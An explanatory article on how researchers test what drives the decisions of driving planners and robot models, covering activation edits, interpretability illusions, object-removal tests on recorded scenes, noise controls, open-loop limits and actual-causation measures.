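In *Words in Motion* (2024), Tas and Wagner edit the internal states of transformers that forecast the movement of road users. They collect states for opposing features, such as low and high speed, and derive a control vector from the differences between the two groups. They then add this vector to the model's state at a chosen strength. They refine the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state using only a few active features, because they expect it to separate the motion features more cleanly.

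The subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two groups. High speeds in driving data come with wide roads and gentle curves, so a "speed" vector might also encode road width and curvature. A tester can check whether the edit also changes the forecast's direction or shape. Forecasting is also separate from planning, so an edit that makes the network predict that a cyclist will speed up changes the car's own path only if the planner uses the forecast.

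Robotics researchers now run similar tests on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found vectors inside such models that change a robot's speed and the height of its movements. Other researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find features without naming them first. The 2026 paper instead picks its features in advance and tests separately whether they can be read and whether they can be controlled. For a feature like height, the tester can then compare the result with the true height. Someone who names a feature after looking at the episodes that activate it most can easily choose a name that fits only those episodes.

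A probe may be able to read a concept from a robot model's activations even when that concept fails to guide the robot's actions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes recovered the link between instruction and scene with over 99 percent accuracy, so the researchers placed the problem later in the model, in the pathway that produces actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) looks for where that happens by patching activations in the action-producing parts of two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. It also cites a finding that averaging activations over positions in the input destroyed information the robot needed for its actions, even though the averaged version could reconstruct the activations well. An edit could therefore change the robot's behaviour by destroying information unrelated to the concept being tested.

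### States the network never reaches

Suppose one number inside a driving planner represents the car's speed and another its stopping distance. In real driving, the two rise and fall together. If a tester sets the speed to 30 metres per second but leaves the stopping distance at 5 metres, the planner is left with a combination that never occurs in real driving. Its response may show nothing about how speed normally affects the path.

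In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that an edit can put a network in an unnatural state even when every edited value is a natural one. For example, if a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, they include (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The team tested three popular editing methods on language models, and each produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

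An unnatural state is harmless if its difference from natural states doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead if it triggers a computation that natural states never trigger. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. An unnatural state is acceptable if an engineer only wants to know whether an edit can make a car brake, but not if the claim is that the car brakes for that reason on real roads.

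In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues found that strengthening an edit raised the success rate at first, then lowered it, which they attribute to activations leaving their normal range. Editing more squares on the long route helped when the edits were weak and hurt when they were strong. Testing at only one strength would not have revealed either pattern.

A tester can check for unnatural states by measuring how far each edited state is from the nearest natural ones and comparing that with the usual distance between natural states. If the distance is too large, swapping in activations from a closely matched scene is often safer than adding a vector. Grant and colleagues also penalise unnatural results during the search for an edit. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought edited states closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. They present the method as a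 first step.

### Waking a dormant pathway

An edit can also produce exactly the expected behaviour through a part of the network that normally does nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains this with a network of three internal numbers. In an invented planner with the same structure, the braking command is 2b + m, where the main route holds m and a side component holds b and a third number, a. Nothing downstream uses a, and b is zero in all normal driving.

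| Run | a | b | m | Braking command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van ahead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Van ahead, with a and b copied from the clear road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Van ahead, with the side component swapped only along the direction a + b | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the last run, swapping along the sum of a and b makes the car stop braking. The swap changes b according to the difference in a between the two roads. Only b is connected to the brakes, and without the swap it is the same on both roads. A tester who saw only this run would wrongly conclude that the side component carries the van concept. Copying the whole side component reveals the error because it has no effect.

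Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". They measured how far an edit reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100 percent meaning no preference remained. Patching a whole component in layer 8 gave −8 percent, so the preference grew slightly. Patching a single direction inside that component, found by searching for the largest effect, gave 46.7 percent. This fell to 13.5 percent after they removed the part of the direction that does not affect the output of the next weights. In the model's main stream of information, where earlier work had located the relevant signal, a direction found the same way kept most of its effect after the same kind of removal, falling from 140.7 percent to 127.5 percent.

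In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to this check. They put all three numbers of the toy network in one layer and apply the check to m, which everyone agrees is the real route. Removing the ignored part of m's direction leaves only 20 percent of the effect, so the check would reject a genuine explanation.

That figure depends on whether the tester rescales the remaining part of the direction to length 1. Rescaling restores the full effect, but the check still fails because the misleading direction a + b then keeps its full effect too. The output is a single number, so only one direction in the layer can influence it, and both candidates reduce to that direction. The check works in the table above because the side component and the main route are separate, so the tester can patch one without the other.

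Wu and colleagues also point out that editing the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a model can spread one signal over several components, so three edits of this size together would change the answer. The same disagreement would arise over a planner if one person measured scores and another measured the trajectory shift.

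Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. If a tester splits a state into perpendicular parts, then for small changes, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the remaining parts have the opposite effect. The sum is exact in the toy planner, where swapping along a + b changes the braking command by −1, swapping along a − b changes it by +1, and swapping the whole component changes it by 0.

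How researchers find the direction therefore matters. One popular method trains the direction so that patching it makes the model give the desired answer, and the training rewards larger effects without limit. In a small language model judging film reviews, patching the resulting direction moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, to matching the effect of replacing the entire review, most of the excess disappeared.

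The Sokoban probes are less open to this objection because Bush and colleagues trained them to read the state, not to change the agent's moves. The objection applies fully to a direction chosen because it best makes a driving planner brake. The safeguard is to copy the whole state at the same place from a matched scene, such as the same road without the van. If editing a single direction has a larger effect than copying the whole state, that effect is suspect.

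### When later layers offset the edit

The opposite mistake is to underrate a part that matters because removing it changes the output little. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how this can happen in language models. After the researchers disabled an attention layer, later layers changed their contributions, and in the middle of the network these changes made up for about 70 percent of the loss. Ranking components by the final change in output would therefore have underrated the disabled layer.

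When removing a concept lowers a planner's score by less than the concept contributed, the natural interpretation is that a backup switched on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers another explanation, that a later component was already opposing the concept. Suppose a stopped-vehicle concept at full strength adds 10 points to the score for stopping, while a later component subtracts 7. Removing the concept also removes the opposition, so the score falls by only 3. The score would also fall by 3 if a backup supplied 7 points when the concept disappeared. Weakening the concept by half, instead of removing it, distinguishes the two explanations.

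| Strength of the concept | Fall in score with an opposing component | Fall in score with a backup that starts below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |

Ahmad and colleagues ran such graded edits on four language models that judged statements true or false. They varied one or two central neurons between their values for a true statement and its false twin, which kept the edits within the natural range. Of the 81 later units that the edits could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those pushed against the central neurons. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three edit strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between. The team had picked the units for their connection to words about truth, so the proportions may not hold for other units or tasks. A planner could also still contain real backups.

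To test a driving planner on a scene with a van, an engineer could lower a concept's activation in steps towards its value in a matched scene without the van, and plot the score of each candidate trajectory. The scores are more useful than the chosen path, which may stay the same for several steps and then jump. The engineer could then repeat the series with the later layers' other contributions held at their original values. If the concept has a much larger effect in the second series, the later layers were offsetting its effect in the first.

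## Removing objects from recorded scenes

Kenny and colleagues needed a car, a test course and a crew of three to find out whether one cone made a planner stop. With recorded drives, researchers can remove objects on a computer and repeat the test thousands of times. Some inpaint the object out of the camera image and rerun the whole planner, which tests everything from perception to the chosen path. Others let the planner detect the object and then blank its entry in the internal list of detected objects, which tests only how the planner uses an object it has already detected.

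### Brake lights and bystanders

These tests check for causal confusion, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates with a dashboard light. A network learns to copy human driving from images that include the view through the windscreen and a light that comes on when the driver brakes. It can match the recordings very well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, it then fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off.

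Good scores on recordings can't rule out that a planner brakes because of the light, since the light and the braking always go together in the recordings. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which two networks of the same design learned to drive in a video game, and only one received the car's past positions. That network predicted unseen recordings better but averaged 6.5 collisions when it drove, against 3.4 for the other.

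*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with a common form of the problem, in which a network given its own history learns to repeat its previous action. In the related inertia problem, a planner given its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes both as still unsolved.

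Both problems can also make a removal test misleading. Suppose the recorded car was already slowing for a pedestrian. A researcher can erase the pedestrian from the image, but the car's falling speed is still in the input, and the planner may keep braking because of it. An unchanged path therefore doesn't prove that the pedestrian never mattered.

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran an early large removal test on networks that forecast a self-driving car's path from a list of road users. Five people watched each scene and picked out the road users who influenced the car. Anyone picked by at least one of the five counted as a cause, and on average 13 percent of road users did. Deleting all the others should not have changed the forecasts, but the forecasting error changed by 25 to 38 percent, depending on the model. Part of this may be a response to how empty the scenes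 became, since the forecasts changed less when fewer non-causal road users were deleted.

The forecast error often fell after a deletion, sometimes even when the researchers deleted the real causes. A forecast can also change a great deal while staying equally far from the recorded path. Comparing the paths a planner produces with and without an object is a better way to measure the object's effect on the planner.

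### How far the path moves

Let pₜ be the planned position at time step t before the edit and p′ₜ the position after it, with T steps in all. The two usual measures of trajectory shift are:

- average shift = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p′ₜ − pₜ‖
- endpoint shift = ‖p′_T − p_T‖

Suppose a car plans to brake for a pedestrian. Its plan puts it 8, 14, 18 and 20 metres ahead after one, two, three and four seconds. With the pedestrian removed, it plans to reach 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres. The average shift is 10 metres and the endpoint shift is 20.

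Many recent planners sample their paths at random, so a single run produces several different ones. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) averages the sampled paths before applying the two formulas. This is steadier than using a single path, but it can hide an effect. If half the paths pass a parked van on the left and half on the right, their average runs straight through the van. Removing the van may make every path go straight ahead, yet the average would hardly change.

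Neither formula records direction, so a path that moves a metre closer to a pedestrian gets the same value as one that moves a metre farther away.

### One object at a time

Panda and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1, a driving VLA (vision-language-action model) from NVIDIA that produces written reasoning as well as a path. They took one crowded front-camera frame from each of 210 scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Software outlined every object it detected, and Google's Gemini filled in each outline with plausible background. This produced 3,062 edited images, each with one object missing.

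| Object | Number | Average shift (m) | Middle half of the values (m) | Endpoint shift (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 | 0.09–0.76 | 1.89 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 | 0.12–1.00 | 1.45 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 | 0.09–0.70 | 1.42 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 | 0.07–0.62 | 1.40 |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 | 0.06–0.64 | 1.32 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 | 0.06–0.57 | 1.02 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 | 0.05–0.39 | 0.98 |
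| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 | 0.03–0.32 | 0.76 |

Removing buses moved the path most, and removing traffic lights moved it more than removing people or cars did, although traffic lights take up little of the image. A few large shifts raise all these averages. For a quarter of the cars, removal moved the path by about 5 centimetres or less, while removing one car moved it by 7.78 metres. Panda and colleagues call the effect of umbrellas negligible, but their average of 0.28 metres isn't far below the 0.35 metres for cars. If the umbrella effect is negligible, much of the car effect may be too.

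Object size makes the ranking harder to interpret. The most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second most influential covered 13,932. Removing a bus may change the plan because the bus was blocking the road, but it also requires filling a large area of the image with invented street, and the planner may react to that.

The result for traffic lights makes the most sense. Erasing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. Erasing a red light removes a waiting car's reason to wait, whereas a car with a green light would have gone anyway. The comparison includes only 119 of the 531 lights, because the software could not identify the colour of the rest.

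Other results are odd. A tennis racket was the most influential object in one scene. Elsewhere, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one stepping into the car's path, and a traffic light whose signal was not visible ranked above the car directly ahead.

The set-up may explain some of this. Panda and colleagues blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, so that an erased object could not reappear in another view or an earlier frame. This unusual input may put the model in states it rarely reaches in normal driving. A still image also does not show movement, so a person who has just finished crossing can look much like one who is about to start.

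They also found that 49.3 percent of removals brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's, and they take this as a sign that the model isn't simply tracking the most safety-critical object. But a removal that nudged the path at random would also bring it closer about half the time.

### Measuring the noise first

The rankings changed a great deal when Panda and colleagues reran the test with different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. Across three seeds, only 39.7 percent of top-three objects stayed in the top three, and an object's rank varied by 4.7 places on average. Three random orderings of about 15 objects, the number in an average scene, would give a spread of about 7.5 places. So the rankings contain some information, but an engineer who used the test to find which object made the car stop could easily get a different answer by rerunning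 it with another seed.

Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. For example, a pedestrian and two red lights may all be reasons to stop, so removing any one of them changes little. This overlap could make each object's effect small, but it wouldn't change the objects' ranking when only the seed changes. That requires randomness in the model's output, which can easily hide small effects.

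An example with invented numbers shows how large this noise can be. Suppose the endpoints of a model's sampled paths vary along the road with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and each run averages six paths. The difference between the average endpoints of two independent runs on the same unedited image would then have a standard deviation of 2 × √(2/6), or 1.15 metres. With no object removed, the average endpoints would typically be about 0.9 metres apart, which is close to the average endpoint shift of 0.98 metres for a car in the table.

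Averaging over many objects doesn't remove this noise, because a distance is never negative. Panda and colleagues average each object's shift over the three seeds, which has the same weakness. Averaging the paths over the seeds before measuring the distance would be better, because random movements in opposite directions would cancel.

Ranking objects by influence also makes the top one stand out, even when the differences between objects are random. On average, the most influential object's shift was 2.43 standard deviations above its scene's mean, and Panda and colleagues interpret this as disproportionate influence. But the largest of 15 random numbers from a bell curve is typically about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and lopsided distributions, which are common for distances, tend to give a larger maximum.

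A tester should therefore first rerun the unedited image with many seeds and record how much the path varies between runs. Panda and colleagues report no such measurement. The shift caused by removing an object is meaningful only if it is larger than nearly all of the shifts between unedited runs. Even then, if 5 percent of objects with no effect pass the cut-off, a test of 3,062 objects could produce about 150 false findings.

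Using the same seed before and after the edit removes much of the noise, but a model that samples its reasoning word by word may still pick a different word after a trivial change, which may alter everything after it. Repeating the test with the same seed and a harmless edit, such as repainting a patch of empty road, measures the size of this effect.

### Following a removal through the network

Panda and colleagues also compared Alpamayo 1's internal states with and without each object. They measured the change as 1 minus the cosine similarity, so the measure is zero when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The model has a vision encoder, a language model and a trajectory expert, which turns the language model's state into a path.

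In the vision encoder, the change at the object's position was around −10⁻⁷. They interpret the negative sign as evidence that the generated background is more self-consistent than the original image. Rounding is a more likely explanation, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1 and 32-bit arithmetic makes errors of about that size. It would still be strange if removing a bus barely changed the encoder's output, so the comparison may have used the wrong positions.

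The object classes started to differ around layer 15 of the language model's 36 layers. By layer 35, the change at the object's position was about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks, and it stayed near zero for cars and bicycles. At the last position, where the trajectory expert takes over, the change peaked between layers 20 and 25 and then fell to a median of 0.0002.

The researchers then grouped the removals by whether the change at this handoff was above or below the median, and did the same for the change in the accuracy of the model's best path.

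| | Path accuracy changed more than the median | Path accuracy changed less than the median |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff changed more than the median | 33.0% | 16.9% |
| Handoff changed less than the median | 16.9% | 33.1% |

If the two changes were unrelated, each cell would hold 25 percent, so the handoff is related to the path. Panda and colleagues call the bottom-left group "silent" and conclude that some influence bypasses the handoff position. That is possible, but noise would also put cases in that cell, because a path that varies at random can change without any change at the handoff.

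The same doubt applies to their finding that the trajectory expert amplifies small differences, more than a thousandfold in some scenes. Dividing a random change in the path by a nearly zero change at the handoff gives a huge number regardless of the object's effect. A firmer test would be to copy the handoff state from the edited run into the original run, keep the seed and everything else fixed, and check whether the path changes.

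### Six planners and a missing pedestrian

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used several of these controls when they erased pedestrians from the input of six planners. They kept only frames in which the pedestrian appeared in only one camera, and they fixed the random seed of one planner, DiffusionDrive, so that its runs with and without the pedestrian used the same noise. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all the original images and in 8.5 percent of the edited ones. Adding patches of generated background to empty road moved the planned paths 5 to 17 percent as far as removing a pedestrian did, so the editing alone accounts for only a small part of the effect.

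A detector can still miss indirect traces of a removed object. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) also discard images in which a shadow or the red glow of a removed car's tail lights still reveals the object. They pair their runs by scene and seed.

Yang and colleagues also darkened each image to imitate night, reasoning that this should not change the correct path. Darkening moved every planner's path more than removing the pedestrian did. On average, the shift from removal was 0.23 to 0.47 times the shift from darkening.

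This comparison is somewhat unfair, because darkening changes every pixel, while removing an object changes a small patch. The detector also lost about a tenth of the pedestrians in the dark, and a careful human would slow down at night. But three of the planners produced faster plans for the darkened images, DiffusionDrive by 37 percent, which is hard to defend.

The more important cases for safety are the 787, across the six planners, in which the path planned with the pedestrian removed would have come within a metre of them. Yang and colleagues counted a response as avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the path and increased the clearance, each by at least half a metre. That happened in 15 of the 787 cases, or 1.9 percent.

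Most of the recorded cars were standing still, so the researchers got nearly all of these cases by giving the planner a false speed of 4 or 8 metres per second. This speed conflicts with the recorded scene, which might confuse a planner. But the recorded speeds alone produced 53 such cases and one avoidance, about the same rate.

The direction of the shifts also matters for explanations. In 121 cases at the recorded speeds, the pedestrian moved the path by at least half a metre and by more than darkening did. Clearance increased in 43 of these cases and decreased in 42. An explanation that named the pedestrian as a cause would have been correct in both groups, but "the car gave way to a pedestrian" would have been false where clearance decreased.

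Some planners also seem careful for a reason unrelated to pedestrians. DiffusionDrive's paths are about half as long as the human drivers' paths, so they rarely reach a pedestrian. At 8 metres per second, removing the pedestrian changed each planner's rate of collisions with the pedestrian's recorded path by at most 3.9 percentage points.

### Blanking an entry in the object list

Inpainting takes time and always leaves some doubt about the invented pixels. Researchers can avoid it when a planner keeps an internal list of detected objects. *CADET* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested SparseDrive, which represents each detected road user as a vector, by setting one vector at a time to zero and rerunning only the stage that chooses the path.

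Deleting an object's vector from the planner's list of objects leaves no patches or shadows behind. But it can't detect the influence of something that isn't on the list, such as a building or a puddle. The other vectors may also carry traces of the deleted object, because the network computed them while that object was still in the image.

Guo and colleagues want to find objects that a planner relies on although they could not affect the drive. For each object i, they first measure its influence, which is the distance between the paths with and without it, divided by the largest such distance in the frame:

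Iᵢ = rᵢ / maxⱼ rⱼ, where rᵢ = ‖path with i − path without i‖

They then estimate from physics how plausible it is that the object should matter:

ρᵢ = cᵢ × max(πᵢ, τᵢ) × ωᵢ

Here c is the detector's confidence, π is how much the object and its predicted movement overlap the car's lane, and τ rises as a collision gets closer in time. The weight ω depends on the type of object and is higher for vulnerable road users. The combined score is:

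score = Iᵢ × (1 − ρᵢ) × (1 + λσᵢ)

The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between conditions such as rain and sun. An object with ρ of at least 0.6 always scores zero, and the method flags any object that scores above 0.5.

The researchers tested the score on 400 synthetic scenes with a mock planner that they wrote to brake for real hazards but also, wrongly, for mailboxes everywhere and billboards in sunny weather. They therefore knew which objects the method should flag. The table shows the results of applying the formula, without its last factor, to the average values for each type of object.

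| Object | Influence I | Physics value ρ | I × (1 − ρ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the lane | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | Protected, score set to 0 |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.13 | Protected, score set to 0 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not flagged |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Flagged |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Not flagged on average |

Billboards influence the mock planner mainly in the sunny third of the scenes, where their influence can exceed the cut-off. Influence alone can't distinguish mailboxes from pedestrians, and the physics value alone can't distinguish mailboxes from trees. Flagging objects by influence alone caught 92 percent of the planted shortcuts, but only 34 percent of the flagged objects were shortcuts, which gives an F1 of 0.50. The combined score reached an F1 of 0.92.

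The benchmark suits the method because its planted shortcuts are stationary objects, mostly beside the road, and the physics rule marks down such objects. The F1 fell to 0.61 on a mock planner that relied only weakly on its shortcuts.

Guo and colleagues tested the SparseDrive planner on 4,016 detected road users in 81 nuScenes frames. Removing a physically relevant road user caused an average relative change of 0.046 in the planned path, compared with 0.005 for an irrelevant one. The ratio is about 9.5 before rounding, so on average the planner relied mostly on relevant road users. But removing the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the path by 0.048 on average, slightly more than removing a typical relevant one.

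That last comparison is between a maximum and an average. Each frame had dozens of irrelevant road users and often no more than one relevant one, so the irrelevant group had many chances to produce a high score. Comparing the strongest in each group would be fairer. The finding still matters to anyone who has to explain a single manoeuvre, because in some frames an irrelevant road user moved the path as much as a relevant one.

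Dividing by the frame's largest influence can also exaggerate a problem, because the most influential object in every frame gets a value of 1, even if it moves the path by a centimetre or less. An engineer should check the raw shift before acting on a flag.

### A score of exactly 1.00

Guo and colleagues also hid the flagged objects from the planner to see whether its path became steadier. One way to test steadiness is to delete the objects that the physics rule considers irrelevant and check whether the path moves. A method that has already hidden all of those objects gets a perfect score, because the test has nothing left to delete and the path can't move. Such a method scored exactly 1.00 with all four versions of the mock planner, however much each version relied on its shortcuts.

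To replace this circular test, the researchers inserted a new irrelevant object into each scene and ran the whole procedure with and without it. The planner scored 0.822 for steadiness with nothing hidden and 0.969 with the objects flagged by the combined score hidden. Hiding everything the physics rule classified as irrelevant gave 0.993, but this hid 67 percent of all the objects in the scenes, and a planner that receives so little input is bound to be steady.

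Only the circular test could be used on the real frames, because nobody knows for certain which objects in them are irrelevant. Hiding the flagged objects raised SparseDrive's score on these frames from 0.887 to 0.896, and Guo and colleagues treat 0.896 as an upper limit. The average distance from the human driver's path grew from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They take such a small change as evidence that this distance doesn't measure what a planner relies on. Alternatively, some of the flagged objects may have been useful.

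### Whether physics can decide what should matter

Guo and colleagues have a good reason to use a rule that isn't derived from the recordings. If the recorded drivers always happened to brake near mailboxes, no statistic from the recordings could show that mailboxes don't cause braking. A rule based on distances and speeds doesn't depend on which things occur together in the data.

But the rule mostly measures whether an object might soon be in the car's way, and good drivers use other evidence too. They slow down when a ball rolls out from between parked cars, because a child may follow it, and they notice brake lights several cars ahead. The rule can also miss ordinary hazards in their early stages. Guo and colleagues report that it occasionally flags a slow, distant vehicle that is about to enter the lane.

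The detector's confidence causes a more serious problem. The detector might report a half-hidden car directly ahead with a confidence of 0.3. Even with full overlap and a weight of 1, the car's ρ is only 0.3. If the car has the largest influence in the frame, its score is at least 0.7 and the method flags it. Hiding the flagged objects would then remove a real obstacle because the detector gave it a low confidence.

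Human judgement is the main alternative, but people disagree as well. In the labels that Roelofs and colleagues collected, 24 percent of the road users that counted as causes were picked by only one of the five people. The instructions also excluded indirect causes, such as the first car in a queue, whose braking eventually makes cars further back slow down.

None of this affects whether an explanation is causally faithful. If the influence measurement shows that a planner brakes for a mailbox, a faithful explanation has to name the mailbox. The physics rule helps with the separate question of whether the planner has a good reason to brake. A low ρ should prompt an engineer to investigate, but it doesn't settle that question.

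### Masked regions and inserted hazards

A removal test can also check a concept explanation. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extracted visual concepts from a driving network and located the parts of the image where the strongest ones were active. Masking those regions in a 13-frame steering sequence clearly changed the steering, while masking the same number of equally sized patches at random positions left it almost unchanged.

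The random patches may have landed on sky or buildings, though, so the result may only mean that the road matters more than the sky. Patches elsewhere on the road would be a stricter control. The test also covers only one short sequence, and during its sharpest turn the steering was nearly the same with and without the masks. Even a clear result would not show whether the concept's name is accurate.

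Researchers can also add an object to test whether a hazard is enough to change the planned path. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out or a collapsed road surface into nuScenes images, producing 3,181 approved pairs. Because the human driver's recorded path may run through the new hazard, they measured whether the planned path entered a marked danger zone. For each of the seven planners, the path entered the zone in more than 78 percent of cases.

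| Planner | Average trajectory shift (m) | Paths that entered the danger zone |
|---|---|---|
| Impromptu VLA | 2.20 | 78.9% |
| AutoVLA | 1.97 | 81.9% |
| LightEMMA | 1.68 | 79.5% |
| VAD | 1.68 | 80.3% |
| ST-P3 | 1.57 | 78.1% |
| OmniDrive | 1.40 | 83.4% |
| DrivoR | 1.25 | 92.1% |

Impromptu VLA shifted most, but ST-P3, which shifted much less, entered the danger zone slightly less often. A large shift means the edit affected the planner, not that the planner responded well. To judge how much each planner's reaction helped, a reader would also need to know how often its original path crossed the same zone.

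The car's history also causes a problem when hazards are inserted. Luo and colleagues left the historical input unchanged, so it still described a car driving along a clear road. A planner that tends to continue what it was doing would drive into the hazard even after detecting it, which is a different fault from failing to recognise the hazard.

### The car never takes the new path

All of these driving tests are open-loop. The planner receives a recorded moment and produces a path, which the researchers measure but the car never drives. The next frame comes from the original recording, whatever the planner chose. In a closed-loop test, on a road or in a simulator, the car acts on each plan, and its new position and speed become part of the next input.

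Small shifts are especially hard to interpret in an open-loop test. Erasing a red light moved Alpamayo 1's average endpoint by 2.24 metres. Over a plan of 6.4 seconds, the length Yang and colleagues give for the later Alpamayo 1.5, a constant difference in acceleration of only 0.11 m/s² would produce that shift. The car would creep forward, and a passenger would barely notice. The same average could also result if the car stayed stopped in nine sampled paths out of ten and ran the light in the other, ending up 22 metres further on.

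The car's motion also depends on later plans, because it replans several times a second and drives only the beginning of each path. If every new plan contains the same small difference, the car gradually speeds up, but the next plan may cancel a difference that came from random sampling. A planner that ignores a pedestrian at 12 metres might still brake at 8, and a test on a single frame would miss that. The low avoidance rate reported by Yang and colleagues therefore doesn't mean that the planners would hit 98 percent of those pedestrians.

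Open-loop tests can also make a planner look better than it is. In the video-game experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, a network with access to the past did better on recordings but worse in actual driving, because its own mistakes became part of the history it copied. Recordings also can't reproduce how other road users react to the car.

The cone test on Motional's car was closed-loop, since the car drove the same stretch again without the cone. An engineer can run the same kind of test with a pedestrian in a simulator, but the pedestrian must be absent from the start of the approach so that no earlier braking remains in the car's history. After a few seconds, the cars in the two runs are in different places at different speeds, and those differences, rather than the pedestrian directly, may cause a later difference in braking. To explain one decision, the engineer would still have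 to stop the simulation at that moment and rerun the planner with only the pedestrian removed.

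## Redundant causes, and tests for necessary and sufficient ones

A tester can check whether a pedestrian caused the car to stop by removing the pedestrian and rerunning the planner, but the result is clear only if nothing else in the scene would have stopped the car. If several objects would each have been enough to stop it, the tester has to remove them together.

### Two parked vehicles

Suppose parked vehicles A and B are both near a planner's path, and the planner brakes whenever at least one of them is near. A second planner on the same street can pass one vehicle without braking, so it brakes only when both are near.

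| Vehicles in the scene | Planner that brakes for either | Planner that brakes only for both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Brakes | Brakes |
| B only | Brakes | Drives on |
| A only | Brakes | Drives on |
| Neither | Drives on | Drives on |

The planner that brakes for either vehicle still brakes if only A or only B is removed, but not if both are. Philosophers call this overdetermination. CADET deletes one object at a time, so it would give both vehicles an influence of zero. Parts of a network that compensate for each other can hide an activation's effect in the same way.

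One remedy is a Shapley split, the calculation behind SHAP. It adds the vehicles to an empty road in every order and credits each vehicle with the change it makes on arrival. Whichever of A and B arrives first starts the braking and gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each vehicle one half, so neither is overlooked. But the relaxed planner produces the same split, because there the vehicle that arrives last gets all the credit. An engineer who reads that A's share is one half therefore can't tell whether towing A away would free the car.

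A measure called the degree of responsibility does distinguish the two planners. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines an object's degree of responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of objects that includes it and changes the outcome when removed. Every object in the set must be needed for that change. Each vehicle scores 1/2 with the planner that brakes for either one and 1 with the relaxed planner.

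The measure comes from the theory of actual causation, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to identify the causes of one particular past event. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, restate Halpern's 2015 version in simplified form. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if:

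1. the facts and the outcome both occurred;
2. changing those facts would have changed the outcome;
3. no smaller part of the set would have done so.

For the relaxed planner, A's presence and B's presence are each a cause. For the other planner, the cause is the pair, and Halpern also counts each part of a cause as a cause. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest when one match would have burned it down, and both are causes of the fire. A faithful explanation of the braking should likewise mention both vehicles, and ideally add that either was enough.

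### When one cause acts first

Pre-emption looks similar, but only one of the competing events is a cause. Elimelech and colleagues retell an example from David Lewis in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Only her throw is a cause, even though Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

Suppose a car brakes for any vehicle blocking its lane within 15 metres. Vehicle A blocks the lane 30 metres ahead, and vehicle B blocks it 60 metres ahead. The car stops behind A and never comes within range of B, so B plays no part in the stop. But if the tester records only whether the car stops somewhere on this street, the removals give the same results as in the table's middle column. The car stops for B if A is removed, stops for A if B is removed, and drives through if both are removed.

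Halpern's full definition gets this right by letting the tester hold other events as they actually were while changing the suspected cause. In the real drive, the car never braked for B. If the tester removes A and still keeps the car from braking for B, the car drives on, so A is a cause by itself. Removing B has no effect, whichever actual events the tester holds fixed. A and B together don't count as a cause either, because A alone already does. The held-concept test likewise removes an object while keeping a concept activation at its old value.

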